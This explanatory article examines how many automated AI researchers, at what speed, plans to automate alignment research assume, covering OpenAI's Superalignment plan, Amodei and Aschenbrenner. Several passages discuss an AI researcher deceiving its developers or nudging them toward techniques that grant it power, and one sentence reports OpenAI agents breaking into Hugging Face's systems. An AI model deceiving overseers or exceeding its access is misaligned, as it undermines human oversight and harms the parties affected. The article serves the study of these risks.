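# How Many AI Researchers, and How Fast? The Scale Assumed in Plans to Automate Alignment Research

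## How is the scale of an automated research plan measured?

Automated alignment research is the use of AI systems to do the research that would make more capable AI systems safe. People who propose it imagine workforces of very different sizes. Experiments so far have run a handful of AI researchers at a time. In AI 2027, a scenario published by five forecasters and writers in April 2025, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of one model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes of millions in *Machines of Loving Grace*. These figures may reflect how many AI researchers the plans need, or only how much hardware is likely to be available.

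### What alignment research is, and why automate it

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when people cannot check the work directly, which is the hard part. OpenAI aligned the ChatGPT of 2023 largely through human feedback, in which people judged the model's answers and training pushed the model towards the ones they preferred. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a team to solve the problem within four years, conceded that this method would stop working at some point because people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

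The daily work is a mixture. Jan Leike, who co-led that team, told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that he would put the tasks in two buckets. One holds ordinary machine-learning engineering: writing experiments, running them, looking at the results. The other holds everything else, including the choice of which experiments are worth running at all. David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sorts the work more finely, into four kinds:

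- carrying out a specified task, such as running a set of tests on a new model;
- open-ended technical work, such as designing a new test for sycophancy;
- formalization, such as defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough that a test for it measures the right thing;
- strategic judgement, such as deciding which threats the field should worry about.

The case for automating alignment research is mostly about quantity and time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that working out how to safely build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could take a huge amount of work. If AI systems are by then speeding up the development of more capable AI, that work will have to happen fast, and humans are slow and scarce. His goal is a system that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He thinks such a system is probably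 much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, though he grants that people dispute this. The dispute matters for scale because, if aligning the AI researcher is as hard as aligning a superintelligence, as *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* allows in its worst case, running more copies of it won't bring a solution closer.

A large workforce is conceivable because software can be copied. A human researcher takes decades to raise and educate, and can't be duplicated. A trained model is a large file of numbers, and a company that wants a second AI researcher loads the same file onto more chips. As Leike told Filan, "all you need to do is buy more GPUs", the processors that run AI models. But if a model can't formalize a problem, running more copies of it won't help. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in a report on how suddenly AI might take over human work, points out that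 automating a task requires both AI good enough to do it and enough copies to replace everyone who does it now.

### Copies, speed and hours

A copy here means one running instance of a model, working on its own task at the same time as others. A copy is better thought of as a stream of work than as a machine, because a single chip can run hundreds of copies at once.

Speed is how fast one copy works compared with one human doing the same task. At 30x, a copy does a month of human work in a day, if both work the same hours. In *Takeoff Forecast*, the supplement explaining the reasoning behind AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) use 30x to mean that a task takes a thirtieth of the time, not necessarily that the model writes or thinks thirty times faster. A model can produce text far faster than anyone types and still lose hours on a wrong approach.

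The measured speed also depends on which human the AI is compared with. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the company's top coder. They asked eight people who work or have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best colleague, compared with everyone being as good as the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. The sample was small and made up of the forecasters' friends, but speeds measured against the best researcher and against a typical one could still differ by several times.

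On a fixed number of chips, running each copy of a model faster means running fewer copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* works through an example with 1,000 chips of a kind forecast for 2027. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), a chip has to read the whole model from memory, along with the working notes of every copy it is serving. If each chip serves 440 copies, the 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. Spreading each instance of the model over ten chips, and serving only ten copies from it, would instead give 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy is then thirty times faster, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls by a factor of about fifteen. The chip is a forecast and the exact figures will be off, but the example shows why a number of copies means very little without a speed.

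Working hours are the easiest factor to forget. A human researcher works about 2,000 hours a year, while an AI copy can work all 8,760, as the copies in AI 2027 do. A copy running at human speed therefore does the work of more than four people.

Multiplying copies by speed by hours worked gives raw labour, which is the total before any loss from duplicated effort or waiting. The natural unit for it is the researcher-year, the work one human researcher does in a year, or 2,000 hours. Take an invented case of 1,000 copies at 10x, running day and night:

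1,000 copies × 10 × 24 hours = 240,000 human-speed hours a day

240,000 ÷ 2,000 = 120 researcher-years a day

Over a full year, that comes to 43,800 researcher-years. Calling this workforce "1,000 AI researchers" would understate its labour by a factor of 44, and calling it "the equivalent of 10,000 researchers" would still understate it by a factor of four, because that figure omits work done on nights and weekends.

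### Labour is not progress

The progress multiplier is how many times faster research advances with AI help than it would without, including all delays. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, a company that achieves in one week with AI what would have taken it five weeks without has a multiplier of 5. Their version measures improvements in the algorithms behind AI capabilities, and the multiplier for alignment research may differ.

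Research labour can increase far more than the pace of progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite a survey from March 2024 in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 AI copies of each person at their company, each working 30 times as fast. That is 900 times the labour, before counting the copies' longer hours. The five estimated that overall AI progress would be about 1.5 to 20 times faster. Five guesses about a hypothetical cannot settle the right number, but even the highest is 45 times smaller than the increase in labour. Similarly, the 200,000 AI copies in AI 2027 are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but they make algorithmic progress only four times as fast.

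Part of the explanation is that experiments take time and use experiment compute, the computing power spent on training and testing models in experiments rather than on running the AI researchers. Adding researchers does not increase this compute. Another part is that humans still do some of the work. If AI does a fraction *p* of the work instantly, the whole job goes at most 1/(1 − *p*) times faster, a rule known as Amdahl's law. For example, if AI instantly does 90 of 100 one-hour tasks, the remaining ten still take ten hours, so the job goes ten times faster. This is why Leike told Filan that he would want 99% or 99.9% of tasks automated.

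*Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* applies the rule to another of Leike's remarks, that automated researchers could do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". Doing a thousand years of work in a week is a 52,000x speed-up, which would require automating about 99.998% of tasks. In a more modest example from the same essay, the AI writes papers that would each take a person 100 hours, and a human spends one hour judging each. Human review limits the gain to 100x, and running more copies of the AI would only add to the papers waiting to be judged.

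As raw labour, though, the same thousand years come to two million working hours. Fitting them into a week of 168 hours would take about 12,000 copies at human speed, or 1,200 at 10x, which is a fairly ordinary computing job. If the phrase instead means a thousand years of progress, it describes a speed-up that may be out of reach.

The difference may be especially large for alignment. Africa holds that the field is short of formalization and judgement, and that execution, which AI is quickly taking over, is no longer the main constraint. Writing in March 2026, he expected AI to make formalization perhaps twice as productive over the following eighteen months, with no sudden jump. He admits that the quantitative evidence on formalization is thin, and he names ways he could be wrong, such as a breakthrough in checking alignment claims. If he is right, a figure in researcher-years mostly measures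 execution, which the field will soon have in abundance.

### What a complete plan would state

Calculating how much alignment research a plan would produce requires four figures: the number of copies, their speed, the share of their work devoted to alignment, and the duration. If the invented company above assigned 5% of its workforce to alignment, it would get 6 researcher-years of alignment research a day, or 540 in ninety days.

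The share of a company's AI researchers that works on alignment can matter as much as their total number. An AI company has many other uses for them, above all making its next model more capable, and AI 2027 forecasts that alignment will get 3% of the leading company's internal computing in 2027. OpenAI's announcement committed 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years, but didn't give a number of copies or a speed. Converting that commitment into researcher-years requires knowing how much computing power one copy uses and how much of the 20% would go to experiments.

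### Permitted, depicted, required

Even complete figures can mislead, because people quote three quite different kinds of statement as if they were alike.

One measure of scale is how many AI instances the available hardware could run, and how fast. Amodei uses this measure when he argues that the resources used to train a powerful model could later run millions of instances of it, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He ties this estimate to the expected size of computing clusters around 2027. He is describing powerful AI in general and doesn't estimate how much of it alignment research would need. He adds that the physical world, or the software the model works with, may limit it.

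A scenario, unlike a plan, describes how events might unfold. AI 2027 presents its scenario as one of many possible futures and states that it is not a recommendation. Its figure of 200,000 AI copies comes from a guess about how much computing power a leading company would have and how the company would divide it, so the figure does not depend on how hard alignment is.

Statements of what a plan requires are much rarer. The closest is Leike's "thousands of years" a week, which he offered as a way to keep up if AI capabilities took off quickly. He also spoke to Filan of "millions of virtual human equivalents", but there he was explaining why human feedback would no longer be enough, not setting a target. With that much research going on, nobody could look at all of it.

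Writers sometimes mix these kinds of figures. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a commentary on AI 2027, equates the scenario's superintelligence, working with hundreds of thousands of copies of itself, with Amodei's "country of geniuses". The comparison is harmless as a way to convey abundance, but it combines a figure from a story with a hardware estimate, and neither shows how many researchers alignment takes.

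### A test for essential scale

This reference uses its own test of whether a plan depends on its numbers or merely mentions them, which is to cut the number of copies a hundredfold and ask whether the plan's own argument still holds. The deadline, the speed and the share devoted to alignment stay the same. The cut is a hundredfold because a tenfold one could fall within the uncertainty of most of these forecasts, and the deadline is fixed because a smaller workforce could otherwise just take longer. If a plan gives no number of copies, the cut applies to the amount of labour its argument calls for.

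Nobody knows how many researcher-years alignment will take, so a plan's scale is judged against the plan's own argument. A plan that meets this standard may still be a bad one.

Scale is essential to a plan if, without it, the plan's own reason for expecting success by its deadline no longer holds. Suppose a company believes that a rival will build superintelligence in 180 days. It estimates that several thousand training methods must first be tried, which will take 20,000 researcher-years. If the 1,000 copies at 10x from the example above all work on alignment, they will supply 21,600 researcher-years by the deadline, just enough to try the methods. Ten copies would supply only 216, and the company would no longer have a reason to expect success.

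Scale is incidental when a document mentions it because the hardware would allow it, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Suppose a second company, with the same deadline, wants its AI researchers to devise one good method for detecting when a model is lying. Its staff will then spend five months testing the method on models they have deliberately trained to lie. The plan mentions that the company's data centre could run a million copies of the AI researchers. With 10,000 copies, the staff would still need five months for the same tests, and they would still trust the method because it had detected the lying models.

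## What scale did OpenAI's Superalignment plan assume, and what has OpenAI said since?

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use "vast amounts of compute to scale our efforts" and align superintelligence step by step. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, would lead a new team called Superalignment. They gave themselves four years, until mid-2027, and the company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

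OpenAI did not say how many copies it would run or how fast they would work. "Human-level" describes the quality of the work, and a system could meet that standard whether it took an hour or a month. "Vast amounts of compute" doesn't specify the number or speed either, since a company can spend computing power on more copies, faster copies or bigger experiments. Leike gave some of the missing detail that summer in two podcast interviews, with Filan and with Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast.

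### Trust before copies

Before multiplying anything, OpenAI meant to make sure that it could trust the first researcher. It listed three pieces of work:

1. develop a training method for tasks whose results people struggle to judge, with AI systems helping to judge them;
2. validate the trained model by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside it;
3. stress-test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that the techniques catch them.

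The order matters because every copy of a model shares the same weights, the numbers that training produced. Human researchers have different blind spots and catch some of each other's mistakes, but if a model overlooks a certain kind of bug, a hundred copies of it will mostly overlook it too. If the model is trying to mislead its developers, its copies probably are too.

Leike worried most about deception. He told Wiblin that an AI system doing alignment research has a big opportunity to nudge people towards techniques that look good but would give it, or later systems, more power. Readers might not notice, since human scientists have sometimes taken decades to uncover fake research. If there were only a single copy of the system, the staff could spend weeks on one suspicious paper, but once many copies produce more than anyone can read, the staff have to rely on whatever grounds for trust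 they established beforehand.

Leike wanted to keep some tests out of training because developers who train a model until it passes a test for deception may only make it good at passing that test. A test not used in training gives independent evidence, and he hoped that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could provide such evidence.

All this would take most of the four years. Leike told Filan that he wanted to know which techniques could align the researcher after two years, and to have the researcher mostly finished after three. That left about one year for the multiplied workforce to figure out how to align superintelligence. He accepted that the schedule would slip if models were not capable enough by then, but in that case the problem would also be less urgent.

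### Why Leike thought human level was enough

When Leike started working on alignment, he expected to have to solve the problem for superintelligence directly, and he didn't know how. He later decided that people could start by aligning a system about as good as the best human alignment researchers, which would help align a somewhat more capable successor, and so on. He argued to Wiblin that if humans can align the next generation of models, an AI as smart as those humans can do it too. He called the first such system a minimal viable product for alignment, because people would need to align only a system on their own level, which they could then run many times.

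This argument assumes that humans could align the next generation of AI, and that each generation is aligned well enough for people to rely on its help with the one after. The AI doesn't need insights beyond human reach, at least at the start. Leike granted that aligning a vastly smarter system might be beyond anyone alive today.

Filan raised a well-known objection with Leike. A useful alignment researcher has to be creative, plan ahead and understand how AI systems go wrong, and an AI with those abilities could be dangerous. Filan asked what would be left for OpenAI to solve if it could safely align such a system. Leike replied that it depends on the order in which abilities appear as models improve. Developers can measure how good a model is at deceiving people, or at copying its own weights out of the company's computers, and compare that with how much it helps with research. He was fairly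 optimistic that models would become helpful before they became dangerous, but he offered no proof.

He was also willing to accept a less capable automated researcher. Staff could split the work into small, self-contained tasks, such as suggesting a follow-up experiment to a paper, and have people judge each step. A model trained this way would not need long-term goals. It would probably perform worse than one trained on whole projects, which would be a serious handicap for a commercial chatbot. But an internal researcher does not have to compete for customers, and the only real alternative is to hire more humans.

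If the safer way of working halves what each copy gets done, running twice as many copies makes up the lost labour, before any parallel loss (the shortfall from duplicated effort and waiting). An organization that can copy its AI researcher cheaply can therefore choose a safer but weaker one.

### Virtual staff in the millions

Leike told Filan that the human team had about 20 people, might reach 30 by the end of 2023, and would probably not pass 100 within the four years. He expected the growth to come from "millions of virtual people". He told Wiblin that the computing pledge could provide "millions of virtual FTEs if we so want".

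Taken literally, an FTE (full-time equivalent) is a unit of labour equal to the work of one full-time employee. A million FTEs would do a million researcher-years of work each year. Because AI copies can work around the clock, far fewer than a million of them could do this much work. The table converts the FTE remark and Leike's "thousands of years" of work a week into the same units, using one million and one thousand, respectively, as the smallest round readings.

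| | Researcher-years a week | Copies needed at human speed, day and night | Copies needed at 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team of 100 | 2 | – | – |
| A thousand years of work a week | 1,000 | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| One million virtual FTEs | 19,000 | 228,000 | 23,000 |

On these readings, the two remarks imply figures about twenty times apart. Leike was speaking off the cuff and probably didn't intend either as an estimate, but both figures would be far larger than the human team.

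Figures of a million FTEs or more also don't fit easily with what Leike said about human involvement. He wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks and people to do the rest. If people do one hour of work in every thousand, a team of 100 can keep up with about 100,000 FTEs. With a million FTEs, the same team could do only one hour in every ten thousand, so AI would have to do 99.99% of the work, and an even larger share with several million.

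Wiblin asked whether a handful of people could lose touch with a million AI staff whose work they hadn't checked. Leike agreed that this was the difficulty the project had to solve. His main hope was scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people judge work that is too hard or too plentiful for them to judge alone. He already had one encouraging result from a randomized trial at OpenAI. People looking for problems in summaries found 50% more flaws when his colleagues gave them critiques written by a GPT-3.5 model.

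That is a real gain, but on a much easier task. Someone who doubts a summary can check the original text, whereas alignment research has no answer key, and experts disagree about which directions are even promising. Leike's workaround was to plant flaws on purpose. Researchers who have made a piece of work worse know which version is worse, so they can measure how often people with AI help spot the difference. The results indicate how well people would catch a capable model's subtler mistakes only to the extent that the planted flaws resemble them.

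### How OpenAI arrived at 20%

OpenAI did not base the size of its computing pledge on an estimate of how much research alignment would take. When Filan asked why it was 20% and not 5% or 80%, Leike answered that the share had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, and small enough for the company to go on training frontier models. He didn't know how much computing the work would need. It might be much less than the pledge or a lot more, in which case the team would have to ask again.

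The pledge covered the hardware OpenAI could use in July 2023 and what it had already ordered. It was for the problem as a whole, so a different team might use much of it to scale up a method that Superalignment had invented. The amount was fixed, and Wiblin told Leike that some people had pointed out it might end up small compared with OpenAI's computing power in later years. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the same chips would make up 1.25% of the total after four years. Leike thought the better comparison was with earlier investment in alignment, which the pledge increased by much more than three times, and he expected to get more if he had a good plan for using it.

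He also told Filan that if automation helps alignment and capabilities researchers equally, alignment gains more, because far fewer people work on it now. This may hold while AI assists human researchers. Once AI does nearly all the work, though, the number of humans on each side matters much less, and the amount of research each side gets depends largely on its share of computing power. A 20% share for alignment would then provide one hour of alignment research for every four hours of other research, if all the computing power went to running AI researchers.

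Leike expected much of the computing power to go to better oversight and large experiments, as well as to copies. He told Wiblin that one of the team's own projects offered a glimpse of what automated alignment research could be like. OpenAI had used GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons do in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron based on the pieces of text that activated it. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activity from that explanation alone, and the accuracy of the prediction became the explanation's score. The team ran this on all of GPT-2's roughly 300,000 neurons.

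No laboratory would have hired people to do that by hand. But most of the explanations were not very good, and neurons are probably the wrong unit to explain, because a single neuron often does several unrelated things. Leike said that running the method on GPT-4 would be very expensive and not yet worth it. His team could already scale up the task almost without limit, but chose to wait until the quality improved.

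### Does the multiplication do the work?

The 2023 plan's optimism about its deadline depends on running many copies of its automated researcher. The first version is designed to be no better than the people who build it. A single copy working around the clock at human speed would add the labour of about four people to a team of 20. That would help, but it is not a reason to expect the team to solve superintelligence alignment within a year of the copy's arrival.

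It is less clear that the plan needs as many copies as Leike mentioned. Whether its argument would still hold with a hundredth as many depends on how quickly AI capabilities advance.

Leike thought a fast takeoff, in which AI systems improve drastically within weeks or months, was reasonably likely, and he wanted to be ready for it. Alignment work would then have to grow in proportion to everything else, and he imagined keeping up by doing thousands of years of it a week. The hundredfold cut would reduce each thousand researcher-years to ten, which is still five times what 100 people do in a week. But the AI systems working on capabilities would not be cut, so the ratio of alignment work to capabilities work would be a hundred times lower than he had in mind, and he would lose his reason for expecting success.

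In a slower scenario, a million virtual FTEs would become 10,000. In the plan's final year they would do 10,000 researcher-years of work, compared with 100 for the largest human team Leike expected. He gave no reason to think this would be too little. A search meant to cover every neuron of a model would reach only one in a hundred, and could miss a sign of deception in the others. For the rest of the research, tens of thousands of FTEs might do as well as millions.

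The plan's scale counts as essential, largely because of the deadline and because Leike and Sutskever wanted a plan that would hold up even in a fast takeoff. Leike told Filan that he put the chance of some version of the plan eventually working at 85%, up from about 60% a year before. A play-money prediction market gave only 15%, but that was the chance of OpenAI succeeding within four years, which Leike thought could be much harder.

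OpenAI counted the problem as solved only once its evidence and arguments convinced the machine-learning and safety communities. Leike also wanted outside auditors to examine the work, because a team can too easily convince itself. AI systems could prepare the evidence quickly, but even a million copies would not shorten the time people outside the company needed to study it, and the plan's final year had to leave time for that review.

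### The end of the team

OpenAI never reached the second stage. In May 2024, ten months after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike resigned and the company disbanded the Superalignment team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised 20%.

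The compute shortage affected the experiments that were supposed to produce a trustworthy AI researcher, before there was one to copy. Leike had told Wiblin that if the problem needed only more GPUs, "we've mostly won", and he was confident that OpenAI would supply them for a good plan.

Leike went to Anthropic, where he later co-authored experiments with small groups of automated alignment researchers. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had listed as a contributor to the announcement, published his own, much larger figures for an automated research workforce.

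### A researcher for AI in general

OpenAI's next target for automated research was broader. On a livestream in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, set a target of September 2026 for an assistant at the level of a research intern and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, made the same prediction on the livestream.

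From 2025, OpenAI's main public goal was to build a general AI researcher, which is a different project from Superalignment. Leike had stressed to Wiblin that his team was not trying to train a good machine-learning researcher. He expected such systems to come anyway, and he didn't think building one would help alignment in particular. The team's job was to make sure people could trust these systems with alignment research when they came.

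OpenAI's description of the scale is about as vague as it was in 2023. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, described building such a researcher as the company's "North Star" for the next few years and reported that OpenAI wanted a system of many agents by 2028. Pachocki spoke of "a whole research lab in a data center". The phrase suggests that AI systems would do every kind of work a lab does, but it doesn't specify the scale, since a research lab can employ a dozen people or several thousand.

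AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, a second-hand account, gives the only hardware figure: the intern would run on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs". It gives no such figure for the 2028 researcher. The number of GPUs is a poor guide to the number of copies. With the chips in the AI 2027 forecasters' example, 100,000 GPUs could run 44 million slow copies or 100,000 copies that are each thirty times faster. Present-day chips would run fewer, and OpenAI may have meant the figure to include the GPUs that run experiments.

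On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had its research intern, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also published figures on its staff's use of AI agents, summarized in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The research organization logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June the agents' total effort was still below the humans', so it more than tripled relative to human labour over the summer.

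If an agent-workday means eight hours of one agent running, 3.1 agent-workdays come to about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each full-time researcher. Use is very uneven, though, and a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once. Among researchers who used coding agents, the median by mid-August was more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the 90th percentile was over $7,000.

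Leike's million virtual staff for a team of 100 would have meant 10,000 workdays of AI labour for each human workday, over three thousand times the ratio of 3.1 that OpenAI reported. Even this comparison can overstate the agents' contribution, because an agent's workday may achieve less than a person's. As eWeek explained, the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

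OpenAI also found that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, the company's coding agent, but more computing power also became available over the same period, so it is hard to know how much the agents contributed. According to Help Net Security, computing power could also limit progress, and this limit could matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

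The agents were doing more at every stage of research, from building code to analysing results, but they rarely did high-level planning. Leike had put ordinary machine-learning engineering and the choice of what to work on in separate buckets, and the agents were automating the first much faster than the second. He had expected this. He told Filan that engineering would be automated without any special effort, and that the alignment team's job was to automate the rest.

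OpenAI acknowledged in September that it does not know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. It had already paused some training after a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that Pachocki warned of the risks and hoped for a slowdown, but OpenAI kept its March 2028 target.

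OpenAI wants the automated researcher to work under human supervision on "deep learning and alignment", but its statement of the goal doesn't divide the work between the two. The 2023 pledge did set an amount aside for alignment. The size of alignment's share could make a large difference. A workforce of 1,000 copies at 10x would do 8,760 researcher-years of alignment research a year with a 20% share, and 1,314 with the 3% that AI 2027 forecasts for its leading company.

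## How many AI researchers do Amodei and Aschenbrenner envisage?

Amodei envisages millions of AI systems working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, envisages 100 million automated AI researchers, soon working at 100 times human speed. Both figures depend on how many chips AI companies will own around 2027, and neither comes from an estimate of how much research alignment needs.

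### Amodei's millions

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, describes how AI could improve the world if everything goes right. He defines "powerful AI" as a model that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do at a computer. The resources used to train the model could run "millions of instances of it", each taking in information and acting at roughly 10x to 100x human speed. The copies could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

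He acknowledged that slow responses from the physical world or from other software might limit the copies. If testing an idea means training a model for a week, a copy running at 100 times human speed still has to wait the week.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated this definition word for word, then used a larger number, asking readers to imagine that the country appeared around 2027 with a population of 50 million, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He wrote that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, but also that the country would take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He did not reconcile these speeds with each other or with the 10x to 100x in his definition.

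Amodei tied only the figure of millions of instances to projected cluster sizes. He introduced the 50 million geniuses with "imagine, say", in a thought experiment where the reader is a national security adviser assessing the new country. Fortune (2026) reported the two figures one after the other, so a reader could easily take both for forecasts.

### From chips to researchers

Amodei does not show how he got from the size of a cluster to millions of copies, but the general reasoning is simple. A company trains a large model on trillions of words within a few months, which takes an enormous number of chips. When the training ends, the company can run the finished model on the same chips. Each copy needs only a tiny part of the cluster, so the cluster can run a great many at once. By a rough estimate, OpenAI could have run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel, each producing 10 words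 a second.

Aschenbrenner published a full calculation in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript that he released in June 2024. He argued there that AI could match human experts at most knowledge work by 2027. Kannegieter (2024) objected that this forecast relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The calculation is in a footnote to the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, and it goes like this:

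1. By 2027, a leading company's chips will be equivalent to tens of millions of A100s, an older Nvidia chip. (His total implies about 30 million.)
2. An hour on one A100 costs about $1. At the price OpenAI charged for GPT-4 Turbo, $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, $1 buys about 33,000 tokens. One chip can therefore produce about 33,000 tokens an hour.
3. All the chips together produce about a trillion tokens an hour.
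4. A person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour.
5. A trillion divided by 6,000 is about 167 million, which he rounds up to 200 million human researchers working day and night.
6. If the company reserves half of its chips for experiments, it still has about 100 million.

This figure is in human equivalents, not copies. For instance, GPT-4 produces 10 words a second, or 600 a minute, which is at least six times the human rate Aschenbrenner uses. By his method, the 300,000 copies of GPT-4 would count as about 1.8 million people.

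Aschenbrenner also counts more chips than Amodei, who considers only the resources that trained the model. Aschenbrenner adds the much larger fleet he expected companies to build for running models. He put the training clusters alone at 10 million A100-equivalents or more. Ten million would give about 56 million human equivalents, enough for 5.6 million copies at 10x human speed or 560,000 at 100x. Amodei's "millions" is therefore plausible at the lower end of his speed range, but at the upper end it would require a bigger cluster or a model that needs less compute to run.

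The second step assumes that the most capable models of 2027 will cost about as much per token as GPT-4 Turbo did. Aschenbrenner defended this by pointing out that GPT-4, though far more capable than GPT-3, already cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release.

The fourth step is shakier, because the 100 tokens a minute is a guess based on how fast a person's internal monologue runs. It makes AI labour look very cheap. In August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 of computing a day. At Aschenbrenner's prices, $600 buys 20 million tokens, which by his method equal the daily work of about 400 people. Nobody at OpenAI has claimed that agents do anything like that much work for each researcher. The comparison is a little unfair, because much of the money pays for agents to read code and files, and today's agents are not the expert researchers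 he had in mind. But if an expert AI researcher needed 10,000 tokens to match each minute of human thought, his estimate would fall from 100 million researchers to one million.

He would probably not have minded. He wrote that the exact numbers "don't matter that much", beyond showing that a huge workforce is plausible.

### From 100 million to 100 million at 100x

Aschenbrenner expected these researchers to become much faster in two ways. One is to run fewer copies, each at a higher speed. He used the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's rule that a company can replace *k*³ copies of a model with one copy that is *k*² times faster. If *k* is 5, 125 copies at 5x become one copy that is 25 times faster, or 125x, which he rounds to 100x. He concluded that a company could run about a million researchers at 100x.

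That million looks too high by his own method. He seems to have applied the rule to 100 million copies, each already working at 5x. But his 100 million were human equivalents, or 20 million copies at 5x. Under Steinhardt's rule these become 160,000 copies at 125x, and their total labour falls from 100 million human equivalents to 20 million.

The other way is to invent a faster model. Aschenbrenner expected that the automated researchers would first try to make themselves 10x or 100x faster. He noted that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, released only a year after the original GPT-4, ran about ten times faster and scored similarly on reasoning tests. If a few hundred people could find such a gain in a year, he reasoned, millions of automated researchers would find similar ones very quickly. He expected 100 million researchers at 100x human speed "not long after" the automation of AI research began.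 This estimate can't be checked against chip forecasts, because it depends on inventions that nobody has made yet.

The table converts the main figures to researcher-years, assuming that the copies work around the clock. It uses one million, the smallest round figure, for Amodei's "millions".

| | Copies | Speed | Researcher-years a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's definition | 1 million | 10x to 100x | 120,000 to 1.2 million |
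| Amodei's country of 50 million | 50 million | 10x | 6 million |
| Aschenbrenner, at first | 100 million human equivalents | – | 1.2 million |
| Aschenbrenner, soon after | 100 million | 100x | 120 million |

The highest figure is a thousand times the lowest, although Amodei and Aschenbrenner were writing about roughly the same year and the same kind of hardware. Most of the difference comes from the assumed speed and from inventions still to be made.

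### A million times the labour, ten times the progress

Neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner expected progress to grow in proportion to the labour. Aschenbrenner thought that about a million times more research effort would make algorithmic progress about ten times faster, so that AI companies would make a decade's progress within a year. He considered limited experiment compute the most important bottleneck, but thought AI researchers would use it at least ten times more effectively than people do, by catching bugs before experiments started, testing ideas on small models first, and learning to predict which experiments were worth running.

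Aschenbrenner got what he called perhaps the most compelling counterargument from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, but they contribute much less to frontier progress than the roughly one thousand people in AI companies who do most of the work on frontier algorithms. Bradbury thought this was because the academics lacked computing power, in which case adding AI researchers without adding computing power might not help much either. Aschenbrenner replied that many of the academics had been working on the wrong problems, without access to what the companies know, and that they can't work at 100 times human speed or read every paper in the field. These points are reasonable, but they don't show how much the extra labour would achieve with a fixed amount of computing power.

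Amodei makes a similar prediction about biology. He compares intelligence to an air force's pilots, who are of little use without planes. He guesses that powerful AI could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as fast, achieving 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

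His reasoning applies only partly to alignment research. Alignment researchers can run many of their experiments entirely on computers, without waiting for cells to grow. But they still have to train models and study their behavior, and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

### Aschenbrenner's proposal for alignment

Aschenbrenner sets out his plan for alignment in a separate chapter, *IIIc. Superalignment*, and calls it the "default plan" for muddling through. Like the OpenAI plan he had worked on, it would first align the automated researchers and then have them align superintelligence.

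Leike wanted the first AI researchers to be at about human level, but Aschenbrenner thought that aligning such a system would not be enough, because AI abilities are uneven. By the time a model is as good as a human researcher at its weakest skill, such as planning, it will be far better than any human at others, such as coding. People would therefore have to align a "somewhat-superhuman" system before they could hand it any research.

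For this stage he kept OpenAI's main methods, such as using AI to help judge a model's work and running tests on deliberately misaligned models. He also suggested building something like a lie detector from the model's internal activity, and reading the reasoning it writes before it answers.

Aschenbrenner was particularly hopeful about generalization, the way a model applies what it has learned to new cases. A model trained to be honest about questions people can check may also be honest about questions they can't check. He and his colleagues at OpenAI had tested a simplified version of this idea by having a small model supervise a larger, more capable one. The larger model did better than its supervisor but did not reach its own full ability. He thought there was a "pretty reasonable shot" that the methods for this first stage would mostly work.

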